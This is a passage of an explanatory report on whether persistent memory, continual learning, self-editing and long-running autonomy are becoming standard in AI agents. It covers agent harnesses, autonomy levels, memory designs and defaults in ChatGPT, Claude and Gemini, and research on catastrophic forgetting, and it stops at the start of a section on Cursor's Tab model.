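# Which once-optional agent properties are becoming standard in deployed AI systems

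## What makes an AI system an agent, and which parts could be left out?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that act on the world, such as running code or sending messages. Tool AI, by contrast, only answers, predicts or advises, and leaves every action to a person. Most agents that companies sell in 2026 have a large language model at their centre, the kind used in chatbots, with a good deal of ordinary software around it.

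Four properties of these systems began as optional extras: memory that lasts between sessions, learning after release, the ability to edit their own instructions and code, and working for long periods without a person. Developers could build a product without any of them, and some very popular products had none. Whether developers can still leave them out is relevant to the long-running debate about whether the world could settle for tool AI.

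### A language model on its own

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed once the developer releases the model. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, it used a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year and that OpenAI had then trained further for dialogue. OpenAI planned to improve the product through "regular model updates" (OpenAI, 2022). Conversations with users did not change the weights, which stayed the same until OpenAI's engineers updated them.

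A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. This includes the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the user has pasted in, and the answer as the model writes it. Developers measure the window in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation, describes it as a "working memory", separate from the text the model trained on. Anthropic's recent Claude models have room for a million tokens and its older ones for 200,000, but accuracy and recall get worse as the token count rises.

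The model keeps nothing between requests. OpenAI's programming guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless" and uses a knock-knock joke as an example. To get a sensible reply to "Orange", the programmer has to resend the opening "knock knock" and the model's "Who's there?" OpenAI can store the exchange on its servers instead, but it still bills the earlier tokens as input with every request.

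A chat model also does nothing until somebody types. For example, a bookkeeper at a fifteen-person firm pastes a supplier's invoice and the matching order into a chat window, and the model replies that the supplier has billed for 44 boxes when the firm ordered 40. That is useful, but the bookkeeper still has to write to the supplier, correct the ledger and make the payment. The next day, the model has no record of any of it.

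### How a harness turns the model into an agent

The harness is the ordinary software around a model. It gives the model tools, stores its notes, and controls when it runs and what it may do. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by an OpenAI engineer (Bolin, 2026), describes step by step how the harness does this in Codex, the company's programming agent.

The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of what the agent may access and when it must ask permission, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message without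 a tool call. The whole process, from the user's request to that final message, is called a turn, and Bolin notes that a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls.

Now suppose the firm connects the same model to a harness that can read the invoice mailbox, search the order records and draft payments at the bank. The bookkeeper types a single request to check this week's invoices and prepare payments for the ones that match. The model's first output is a request for the list of new emails. The harness fetches the list, and the next two outputs are requests to open the first of eleven invoices and to look up its order. After about forty model calls, ten draft payments are waiting at the bank, and the closing message is a question about what to do with the four extra boxes.

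Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that the same underlying model, with the same weights, can have very different agentic profiles depending on its tools and environment.

Every result makes the prompt longer, so a long turn can exhaust the context window. Codex handles this by compaction. Past a set threshold, the harness replaces the conversation with a much shorter list of items that represents it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that goes further and splits the agent into separate parts. A session log records every event, the harness runs the loop, and code runs and files change in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Because the log is stored outside the harness, a new harness can read it after a crash and resume from the last event.

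Developers can also remove parts of a harness later. Anthropic added context window resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as the window filled up. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this tendency, so the resets were no longer useful.

### The four properties

The invoice assistant so far is an agent with none of the four properties. Each of them changes what the bookkeeper has to do.

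Persistent memory is information from earlier sessions that the system stores outside the weights and uses in later ones. For example, a bookkeeper explains in March that one supplier always splits an order over two invoices. An assistant with persistent memory saves a note about this, and in April the harness puts that note into the context window. Without persistent memory, the assistant flags the split order every month and the bookkeeper has to explain it again. The mechanism can be simple. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the software developer Willison (2024) found that OpenAI's first version used a tool named "bio" to save notes, which then appeared in the context of later conversations. Compaction does not count as persistent memory because it only shortens a session already under way.

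Continual learning, in the strict sense, means that a model's weights keep changing after release as a result of its use. If the bookkeeper corrects the assistant's reading of several hundred smudged delivery notes and those corrections alter the weights, the assistant then reads smudged notes better with no reminder in its context window. Without continual learning, it keeps making the same mistakes until somebody writes a helpful instruction or the developer releases a better model. The strict definition distinguishes this kind of change from saving a note, which people often also call "learning". A developer that trains its next model partly on users' conversations is a borderline case, because use does drive the change, but in large batches and for everyone at once.

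Self-editing means that an agent changes the instructions, skills, tools or code that govern its later behaviour. A skill is a stored set of directions for one kind of task. Much of what steers an agent is ordinary text. For example, Codex takes its standing instructions from files that come with the program or that the user supplies. An agent that can write to such files can change how it will work next time. The invoice assistant might add a rule to its checklist to look at the delivery note before the order, or write a small program that extracts totals from one supplier's odd layout and keep it as a new tool. Without self-editing, a person has to notice the problem and change the checklist. Self-editing can be hard to distinguish from memory, because a remembered fact ("this supplier splits its invoices") may sit in the same file as an edited instruction ("stop flagging split invoices").

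Long-running autonomy is work that continues for hours or days, or restarts on its own, without a person directing each step. Our assistant would start at two every morning, go through the mailbox, write to the supplier about the four boxes, and follow up three days later if the supplier hadn't answered. Without this property, it would work for a few minutes when the bookkeeper asked and then stop. People use "long-running" in several senses. In *Long-running Agents*, the engineer Osmani distinguishes a process that runs for hours or days from an agent whose identity outlasts any single task, though he adds that the two blur in practice. Only the first is long-running autonomy as defined here. An identity that accumulates knowledge of its user falls mostly under persistent memory.

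A developer can combine the four properties in any way. For example, a nightly job may start from a blank context each time, and an assistant with years of notes may act only when asked.

### In what sense they were optional

People wanted ChatGPT before it had any of the four properties. In 2022 it was a dialogue service, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe its GPT-3.5 version as a system that needed a person to start each task and could take no action online. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) introduced its first tools in March 2023. More than a year after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a test of memory with a small portion of users, who could turn it off.

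A chatbot might do without these properties while a true agent could not, so the definition of an agent matters as well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions from computer science, dating from 1995 to 2024, and drew out four dimensions:

- Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control.
- Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it.
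- Goal complexity runs from a single direct aim up to many subgoals that the system must balance and put in order.
- Generality is the range of tasks and domains in which the system works well.

The four criteria do not include memory, learning or self-editing. This definition treats memory as part of the scaffolding that developers build around a model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same four criteria to choose its products. In practice, it required as few as three tool calls in a row without help, which the invoice assistant would make in its first minute.

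*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of an agent. It organises its survey around five dimensions, which include learning and adaptation as well as "temporal coherence" (consistency across memory, context and intent). The framework it builds on measures how closely a system resembles an agent, so a system without memory scores low but is not excluded. The company definitions it quotes include fewer properties. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic describes models that direct their own processes and use of tools.

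Long-running autonomy was the least clearly optional of these properties. Every account requires some autonomy, and one of the seven definitions, by Shavit and colleagues in 2023, mentions progress towards goals "over an extended period of time". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest task length as a rough measure of goal complexity. But developers could leave out the long duration, since a system that works autonomously for only four minutes can still be an agent.

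### Five levels of autonomy

How long an agent works is a separate matter from how much say a person has while it does. For the latter, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed a scale based on the user's role. Graded scales of this kind go back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operated undersea equipment, and the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted the five-level version for agents that companies build in-house. Applied to the invoices, it looks like this:

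| Level | User's role | What happens at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The bookkeeper does the work and calls on the agent for single jobs, such as adding up a column. |
| L2 | Collaborator | The two plan together and divide the pile. The bookkeeper can take over any invoice. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks for the bookkeeper's knowledge and preferences along the way. |
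| L4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it is stuck, needs a password, or reaches an action that requires consent. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent pays the bills. The bookkeeper can read the log or shut everything off. |

Feng and colleagues ran the same request, for an account of generative AI's economic effects in the United States, at all five levels of autonomy with the same model, tools and computer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can keep a very capable agent at L1, or run a weak one at L5 if its job is simple enough. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that can only call a calculator but runs unattended in the background all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

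The upper levels are less distinct than they appear in the table. Feng and colleagues worry that L4 users will approve whatever they are shown, and they concede that an L4 agent that needs only one click to take a harmful action may be about as risky as an L5 agent. A level describes how the developer designed the agent, which may differ from how the bookkeeper uses it when busy.

### Goals of one's own

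Even if an assistant had all four properties and ran at L5, its goal of paying only what the firm owes would still come from the firm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat where a system's goals come from as a separate question. Systems that generate their own goal structures without limit occupy the top level of their goal-complexity scale, one level above where they placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. Their account doesn't require human-like mental states. Staufer and colleagues likewise use "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computation, without claiming human-like intention.

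The distinction can be blurry. Any capable agent produces subgoals that nobody typed, such as writing to a supplier, and an older definition by Franklin and Graesser includes the phrase "own agenda". Self-editing blurs the distinction most, since the file that an agent rewrites may be the one that states its goal. Still, anyone can check from the outside whether a product has persistent memory or runs overnight, and the answer does not settle whether the product wants anything.

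### Four stages of adoption

"Standard" is a loose word for a product feature, so it helps to split it into stages that call for different evidence.

A property is *offered* when a customer can get it. Product documentation and release notes are enough to establish this, and they usually give the terms of access. For example, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, from May 2026, describes memory as in public beta and a newer feature of the same service as available to developers on request.

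A property is *on by default* when it works for a person who has never opened the settings menu. The evidence is the default setting, which can differ between free and paid accounts or between countries. Users may still be able to turn the property off. For example, an OpenAI help page from June 2026 describes how ChatGPT users can delete what the system has stored and turn memory off.

Calling a property *widely used* requires data on the share of accounts or sessions in which it does something or, failing that, a careful survey. Announcements don't provide this, and many surveys measure something vaguer. For example, McKinsey found in mid-2025 that 62% of respondents worked at organisations that were at least experimenting with AI agents (cited by Staufer and colleagues), but this figure doesn't show whether any of those agents kept a memory or ran overnight.

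To judge whether a property has reached the last stage, *hard to do without*, one can check whether buyers refuse products that lack it, whether rivals without it keep their customers, and what users lose when they switch it off. Suppose our firm turns off the nightly run. If the bookkeeper just starts the assistant after breakfast, long-running autonomy was a convenience. But if the firm has since let the bookkeeper go, and its suppliers expect an answer by morning, it will have to hire someone.

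## How does persistent memory work, and how many assistants now have it switched on?

Every memory feature stores some text from one session and puts the useful part into the context window of a later one. Products differ in who writes the text, when, and what happens to it once it stops being true.

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post about ChatGPT's redesigned memory, shows why that last problem is hard, using the example of a trip to Singapore. In May, the user mentions travelling there in July, and the plan should shape any advice about hotels. In July, the user is in Singapore. By August, the trip is over and should not affect where the assistant looks for restaurants. Four memory designs are in use, and each handles the trip differently.

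### A list of saved facts

ChatGPT's first memory feature was a list of notes tied to the user's account. When a user asked it to remember a July trip, for example, the model called its note-saving tool, the harness added a line to the list, and later conversations started with the list in the context window. OpenAI acknowledges that the model relied on strong cues like this before it saved anything. A user could spend half an hour comparing Singapore hotels without using the word "remember", and nothing might be added to the list.

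The line is still the same in August because nothing in the design rechecks it. In OpenAI's example of the result, a user who is back home in California asks which takeaway places are still open. Using the stale note, ChatGPT gives the time in Singapore (5:19 on Sunday morning) and suggests McDonald's delivery there. When the trip is correctly recorded as past, it lists restaurants near the user's home.

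One clear advantage of the list is that anyone can read it. Each item is a short statement that the user can delete.

### Search over past chats

Anthropic instead started by letting Claude search past chats. According to TechRadar's *You can now give Claude access to memories of previous conversations*, the first version did this only when the user explicitly asked. Willison found that Claude had two tools for this, one that searches old conversations for relevant passages and one that fetches recent chats in date order.

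Suppose the user asks in August which Singapore hotel they had liked best. The model calls the search tool, the harness searches the stored chats and adds the matching passages to the prompt, and the model answers from those. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* calls this method by its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation. Nobody has to update the record of the trip, since the chat from May stays unchanged and the model only has to take account of the date.

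But the assistant searches only if something in the conversation prompts it to. A request for takeaway gives it no reason to look up the old Singapore trip, so the trip can't distort the answer. It may also have no reason to look up the user's nut allergy, which could matter much more.

Willison liked the design because the tool calls are visible, so users can see when Claude consults an earlier conversation and what it looked for.

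### A profile rewritten in the background

To keep ChatGPT's memories from going out of date, OpenAI uses a process it calls dreaming. The process runs outside any conversation, reviews many of a user's chats, and writes a summary of what seems to matter about that person. ChatGPT uses the summary when it is likely to improve a reply, and later runs revise it. The user doesn't have to say "remember", because the process can pick up a planned trip to Singapore from an ordinary chat about hotels. OpenAI says that after the trip ends, the process rewrites it in the past tense and adds the year.

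The first version of dreaming dates from April 2025. It ran alongside the saved list for over a year, and OpenAI admits that it could not have served as the whole memory system. The June 2026 version can serve as the whole system, though users who have it can still switch back to the list.

The drawback is that users can no longer see what the system has written. VentureBeat reported in April 2025 that ChatGPT's settings page showed saved memories but not what the product drew from chat history. Willison (2025) objected to the feature in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*. OpenAI has since added a summary page that shows some of this information.

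A profile of this kind is also difficult to undo. Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, points out that ChatGPT's controls work on individual items, and that returning to the saved list does not restore an earlier version of the profile. Arize says that dreaming, Anthropic's process for working on agents' stored notes, leaves the original notes unchanged and writes a new version alongside them, so a person can compare the two.

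Claude's chat memory used to work more like OpenAI's, keeping one summary of the user's conversations and updating it every 24 hours. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the summary with short files, one per topic, that Claude writes during the conversation. OpenAI had moved from notes made during the chat to a background process, and within three months Anthropic moved the opposite way, so neither company seems to regard the design as settled.

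The topic files can keep up with a change that the user mentions. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Anthropic's announcement of the change, gives the example of a deadline that moves to September. The user mentions the new date, and the next conversation starts from it. But Anthropic describes no separate step for facts that expire, such as the Singapore trip, and a returning traveller may never tell Claude that the holiday is over.

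### Notes in files

Coding agents often keep their memory in ordinary files. The software developer Reece (2026) says that Codex and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, update their memory through "lots of Markdown files". Markdown is plain text with a few marks for headings and lists, so a person can open the notes in any text editor.

When the agent learns something worth keeping, it writes a line to a file. At the start of a later session the harness loads that file, or the agent opens it when a task requires it. Suppose a programmer tells the agent not to release anything in July because she will be in Singapore. The agent adds the rule to its notes. The rule is still there in August, and an agent that reads "July" without checking the year could apply it again next summer. Outdated entries are as much of a problem here as they were in ChatGPT's saved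 list, but the programmer can find the line and delete it in a few seconds. If the project keeps a history of its files, she can also see when the agent added it.

Reece calls this approach "fairly transparent", which seems right as long as the files stay short. People can inspect a folder with hundreds of notes, but few will read it.

A single company may run several of these memories at once. Since the August redesign, Claude's chat product and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, have shared a memory. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, does not use this memory. Cowork uses it only when running in the cloud, not on the user's own computer.

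### OpenAI's tests of the 2026 design

OpenAI tested ChatGPT's memory on three abilities and compared the 2024 list, the 2025 combination of list and dreaming, and the 2026 system.

- Recall of facts: an underwater photographer asks what to buy for a flash system, and the answer should fit the camera and housing that the photographer has already described.
- Preferences: a vegetarian asks for meal ideas, and the suggestions should contain no meat.
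- Time: the right answer depends on what has happened since the user last mentioned something, as with the takeaway after the trip.

Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives the scores for the last two systems. Recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. For the original list, Glasp gives a recall score of 41.5%, and AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul* puts accuracy over time at 9.4%. Both are minor outlets that repeat OpenAI's numbers, but one would expect the very low score, because a list that nobody revises should fail almost every question whose answer changes over time.

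The improvement is large, but the new system still got about a quarter of the time-sensitive prompts wrong and missed a preference in nearly three out of ten cases.

OpenAI's scores are for the memory system used by Plus and Pro subscribers, and the company did not say how many test prompts it used. Most people use the free version, where OpenAI could offer dreaming only after cutting the computing power it requires by a factor of about five. The company considers this lower-compute version good enough for free users but published no separate scores for it.

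Another gap is that all three tests concern situations in which memory should influence the answer. An assistant that mentioned a user's love of wildlife photography in every reply, including one about a tax form, might still do well on them. The preference test could detect a breach of an explicit request, such as "don't bring up Stan again" (one of OpenAI's examples), but not a mention of Stan that upset a user who had never thought to forbid it. The scores also don't measure how often the profile contains false information that no test question touches.

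### Dates and defaults

ChatGPT was the first of the three to offer memory to everyone. After the small test in February 2024, OpenAI extended saved memories to free, Plus, Team and Enterprise accounts that September. On April 10, 2025, it let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, initially for Plus and Pro subscribers. Free users got a lightweight version from June 3, 2025. According to TechRadar's *Free ChatGPT users can finally stop re-explaining themselves in every session*, the free version remembers days of conversation, while the paid version remembers months.

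OpenAI released the 2026 design in the same order. Its *ChatGPT release notes* record that the design went to Plus and Pro users in the United States on June 4, with free users and other countries due over the next few weeks. That expansion was still under way on June 12. In October, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* still warned that features and controls vary by plan, region and platform.

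Anthropic brought memory to Claude's free users about seven months after releasing its first memory feature. That first feature, which searches past chats when the user asks, arrived in August 2025 for businesses and for subscribers to Max, Anthropic's most expensive personal plan. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) reports that automatic memory reached Team and Enterprise customers in September and began to reach the personal paid plans, Pro and Max, in October. Free users got it on March 2, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026).

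Anthropic's August announcement states that memory is on by default on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Accounts from that spring didn't quite agree on the default. Engadget's *Anthropic brings memory to Claude's free plan* presented memory as an option for users to enable, while Glennon's guide for Syracuse University, *Claude Has a Memory. Here’s How to Use It*, told readers that Claude was already building up a picture of them "quietly, in the background".

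Google's rollout depended more on geography. 9to5Google (2025) reported on August 13 that Gemini would start using past chats for free and paying users in some countries, with the setting on by default. The European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland were to follow within weeks, but PPC Land dates the start of the British rollout to April 29, 2026, more than eight months later. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* confirms that the setting is on by default there. In Canada, paying subscribers got the feature first, and Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* announced the following year that everyone would get it, again on by default.

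The companies differed most in Europe. In June 2025, ChatGPT's memory was on by default everywhere except the EU and some other European countries, BGR reported, and TechRadar found that free users in nearly all of Europe had to opt in. Google took longer to bring memory to Europe but had it on by default from the start, according to The Decoder. The two companies may have judged the same legal risk differently, or OpenAI may have changed its European setting since then.

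| Product and plan | Does memory start switched on? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal plans | Yes in most countries. Free users in most of Europe had to opt in as of June 2025. | Details vary by plan and region. Parents can manage the controls on linked teen accounts. |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare and regulated Enterprise workspaces | No, for the 2026 design | An administrator has to make it available. |
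| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes | Search over past chats requires a paid plan. |
| Claude Team and Enterprise | No | An owner has to turn it on. Organisations with HIPAA (US health privacy), public-sector or custom retention agreements can't have it. |
| Gemini, personal accounts | Yes, in the countries where Google has launched it | Users must sign in. Saved information excludes under-18s. |

The age limit in the last row comes from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, which describes it as applying "for now".

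All three products come from American companies with similar customers. Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and the main Chinese assistants also have very large audiences, and they may not follow the same pattern.

### What users can see, edit and delete

ChatGPT's memory summary is a page of text about the user. The user can type a correction, highlight a passage that is wrong, or select "Don't mention this again". A list of sources below a reply may also show the past chats, files or emails that contributed to it. OpenAI says that the summary may leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary", and that the sources may not include every factor that shaped a response. A user who doesn't find something in either place therefore can't be sure that ChatGPT hasn't stored it.

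Deletion takes more work. "Don't mention this again" only makes the subject come up less often and doesn't delete the original. To remove the Singapore trip completely, a user would have to delete the saved memory and the chat that first mentioned the trip, then check the summary, archived chats, stored files and any connected app, such as the Gmail account with the hotel booking. OpenAI may still keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

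Turning memory off does not delete past chats, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user later turns it back on. OpenAI may also make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, regardless of the memory setting. Users can keep a single conversation from creating memories by using a temporary chat.

Claude users can open, edit or delete every topic file. They can also pause memory, which keeps the existing memory without using it, or reset it, which permanently erases it. Unlike ChatGPT, Claude doesn't later go back to conversations held during a pause.

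By default, Claude does not store information about health, race, religion, politics or gender identity. Users can change this, and they then see a notice each time Claude saves such information. The Next Web cites David Gewirtz of ZDNET, who objects that repeated warnings may not reassure someone who wants help with a painful subject. Claude does not store certain other information whatever the user chooses, including criminal history, immigration status and financial account numbers.

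Under Claude's old daily summary, deleting a conversation also removed whatever Claude had drawn from it. In the new design, Anthropic explains, memory entries remain after the conversation is deleted, and the user has to delete them separately. The Next Web adds that Claude used to wait until a chat had ended, which gave the user a moment, now lost, to decide that the exchange wasn't worth keeping.

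In November 2026 Google introduced an equivalent for Gemini, a memory summary that sorts stored information under headings such as work, relationships and interests. Users can edit or remove entries and view the history of changes. Google says the summary is available only to adults in the United States who have a paid plan and use Gemini in English. But Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, found it working in a browser on a free account outside the country. If Google enforces its stated conditions, many people whose Gemini memory is on by default will have no access to the page that lists what it contains.

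### How far adoption has gone

Memory is on by default in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for most personal accounts, including free ones.

Persistent memory is very probably in wide use too, although the direct evidence is thin. OpenAI designed its 2026 system to address problems it had observed with memory across "hundreds of millions of users". Most of them presumably never changed the setting, but we can't tell from a default how many people have switched memory off. OpenAI does report on a related choice in its release notes, which state that over 70% of the people who use ChatGPT's health feature let it consult their connected health data without asking each time. That suggests many people will give up some privacy for convenience, but these users had already chosen to share their medical records, so they are a poor guide to everyone else.

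Consumers can still manage without memory. With it off, ChatGPT still answers questions, but the user has to explain more. Turning it off now means losing more, though, because companies have begun to build other features that depend on it. The annual review of a user's chats described in OpenAI's help page *Your Year with ChatGPT* requires both memory settings to be on. Computer History, an optional record of what the user does in other apps on a Mac, also depends on memory. A user who confines memory to a single project can't use ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, inside that project. Most people don't need any of these features, but ChatGPT Work is a main part of the paid product.

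The coding agents Codex, OpenClaw and Claude Code all offer memory, but Reece's remark about their files doesn't establish how many programmers rely on it. Losing memory may also matter less for coding agents than for other assistants. A software project already keeps its code, its documentation and usually a record of every change, so an agent that starts with no notes can recover much of what it needs by reading them. But it can't recover anything the programmer only said aloud, such as why there were no releases in July.

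Business platforms offer memory but often leave it off by default. Anthropic's older Enterprise memory was on by default for the whole organisation, while the new one is off until the customer chooses to turn it on. For companies that build their own agents, memory in Anthropic's managed service was still in public beta in May 2026. Early results may persuade some of these companies to use it. Glasp reports that agents at the legal AI company Harvey completed roughly six times as many tasks once they could carry workarounds from one session to the next, though this is Harvey's account of its own tests.

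Businesses have more to lose than consumers if they turn memory off and later change their minds. An owner who turns off Claude's memory for an organisation immediately deletes every member's memories, and turning it back on does not restore them.

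## Do deployed models keep learning after release?

None of the memory designs described so far change the model's weights. Companies still say these products "learn", and they use the same word when they retrain a model or let its weights change during use. S&P Global (2026) noted a common perception that generative AI applications learn as they are used, although most of those in use do not update their weights as they run.

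### Three things sold as learning

Suppose the invoice assistant keeps reading one supplier's handwritten 7 as a 1, and the bookkeeper corrects it. The correction could persist in three ways.

With persistent memory, a deployed system can save what it learns as a note in its context, such as "this supplier's 7s look like 1s". Researchers have built whole systems around such notes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes one in which agents learn from feedback in deployment while their weights stay frozen.

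**Retraining by the developer.** The developer collects corrections from thousands of firms, trains a new version and releases it to everyone. The assistant now reads the 7s correctly without a note, but the bookkeeper had to wait for the release.

**Weights that change during deployment.** A correction directly changes the weights of the model in use, without a separate release. Strictly speaking, only this kind of update is continual learning.

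Using "continual learning" loosely makes the field look further along than it is. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups whose core business is some form of continual learning, but its definition includes saved memories and agents that revise their own instructions. It predicts that these methods will spread first because they are cheap, easy to inspect and easy to undo, and calls regular weight updates "a harder step".

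### Catastrophic forgetting

The same weights in a neural network contribute to many abilities, so an adjustment that teaches the model one thing can damage its other abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, they first observed it in tiny models over 35 years ago, and it still affects large language models.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured how bad it is. They took a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and taught it twenty invented facts one after another. For example, one fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After each fact they merged the change into the weights and trained the next fact on the altered model. At the end they asked about the first nineteen, including questions that required some reasoning, such as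 whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. (It would melt.)

After training that repeated the same statement in two formats for every fact, the final model answered 1% of these questions correctly. After training on 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46%. The original model scored 91% when given the relevant fact in its prompt, though under more lenient marking. This suggests that putting a single fact in the context window still works better than training the model on it.

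How an earlier fact was taught made little difference to whether the model remembered it. In a separate test, the model was taught one fact and then ten more. It answered 8 to 9% of questions about the first fact correctly when the later ten came as repeated statements, and 44 to 48% when they came as varied examples. This is a problem for a deployed product, because keeping an old skill may depend on the quality of what later users type.

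The model had partly lost the ability to use the forgotten facts, rather than the facts themselves. O'Neill and colleagues also tracked the probability the model assigned to a plain statement of each fact, which rose when the fact was taught. For facts taught by repetition that the model later got wrong on every question, a median of 69% of that rise remained.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), thinks forgetting is "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from experience. The jump from 1% to 46% offers some support for his view, because it came from better training examples alone. But the model still got more than half the questions about nineteen facts wrong, so it is far from being able to absorb a year of a company's work.

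### Manipulation and misread feedback

Transformer points out that if a chatbot updated its weights whenever it got feedback, bad actors could easily make it racist. Well-meaning users could also damage it, because enough small updates would probably make it forget its original training.

Even honest feedback can be hard to interpret. A user who replies "too long" to a summary may want shorter summaries, shorter answers to everything, or a shorter version of that one document. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats this as the central problem in learning from logged conversations. A single message may support several changes that apply in different circumstances, or no lasting change at all. Its proposed method therefore updates the weights selectively and tries to limit each change to the situations the feedback was about.

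A wrong guess saved in a note affects one user, who can delete it, but one trained into the model's shared weights affects every user, and nobody has a reliable way to find and remove it.

### The loss of a fixed version

Businesses also need to know which model they are using. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that the biggest drawback of updating a released model is losing its certification, and that computing time matters less. A released model accumulates benchmark results, integration tests, reviews by people who have tried to make it misbehave, and sometimes an outside sign-off. Each of these applies to one exact set of weights, so if the weights change, somebody has to do the work again.

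Updating weights after release also makes everyday mistakes harder to investigate. If the invoice assistant pays the wrong supplier on Tuesday, the firm will want to rerun the same request on Wednesday to find out why. It has a fair chance of reproducing the mistake if the weights are frozen and the inputs are the same. But if the weights changed overnight, the firm may never see the mistake again and won't know whether it is gone.

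### The cost of a billion different models

A developer could avoid some of these problems by giving each user a personal version of the model, so that one person's feedback changes only that person's version. The usual approach is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model, rather than copy the whole model. Google already lets business customers train adapters for its Gemini models, but the customer has to start a separate training job, and the model doesn't change as people use it.

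Some illustrative numbers show how this compares with text. Suppose a service has a billion users and each has a 1 GB adapter:

1,000,000,000 users × 1 GB = 1,000,000,000 GB, or one exabyte.

Now give each user 20 KB of notes instead, which is roughly 3,000 words:

1,000,000,000 users × 20 KB = 20,000,000,000 KB, or 20 terabytes.

The notes for all billion users would fit on one large 20-terabyte hard drive. At 1 GB each, the adapters would fill 50,000 of these drives, not counting backups. Adapters can be much smaller, but even at 100 MB each they would fill 5,000 drives.

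A company with a billion users could probably afford the drives, but answering questions is harder. A server normally handles many people's requests at once using one copy of the weights, which is much of why chatbots are cheap to run. A personal adapter has to be in the chip's fast memory when its owner sends a message. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 GB of this memory, so it could hold at most 80 of our 1 GB adapters, with no room left for the model itself. Notes don't need separate weights because they are added to the prompt as text.

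For heavy users, training information into a model's weights can cost less than supplying it in the prompt. Gradient Flow observes that a company which feeds its documents to a model at the start of every session pays to process the same text each time. Several startups are betting that training on frequently used information would be cheaper, and that a small model trained this way could beat a much larger one on a narrow task. This approach makes more sense for a law firm that shares one adapter than for a service that needs a separate adapter for each of a billion people.

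### Older systems that learn from use

Recommender and advertising systems have long learned from clicks. When somebody watches a video to the end or ignores an advertisement, that becomes a training example, and the operator continually uses such examples to adjust the model that ranks the next items. Transformer describes social media algorithms as "kind of" learning continuously.

These systems have a much easier task than a chatbot does. They mostly predict a few numbers, such as the chance of a click, and each prediction can be checked within seconds or minutes. Forgetting also does less harm, because last year's clicks are a poor guide to what people want today. But these systems don't make continual learning look appealing. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in Transformer, fears that a fast, personal feedback loop into a company's AI would bring "all other types of dystopian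 outcomes", and would rather not see continual learning offered to the public on the current path.

Manufacturers also want deployed models to keep learning because their products change. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used five years of data from Bosch, the German engineering company, to study models that support maintenance decisions. The data grew to cover 25 product configurations over that time. A model has to learn each new configuration without getting worse at those still in production, and the machines generate too much data for Bosch to keep it all and retrain from scratch. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

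That study used past data, but companies also sell the technique. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec, which makes image-recognition software for factories, has added a continual learning feature for production lines that change.

### Cursor's code models

The best-documented case among language models is Tab, a model in the AI code editor Cursor. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a great deal of data on which suggestions people want.

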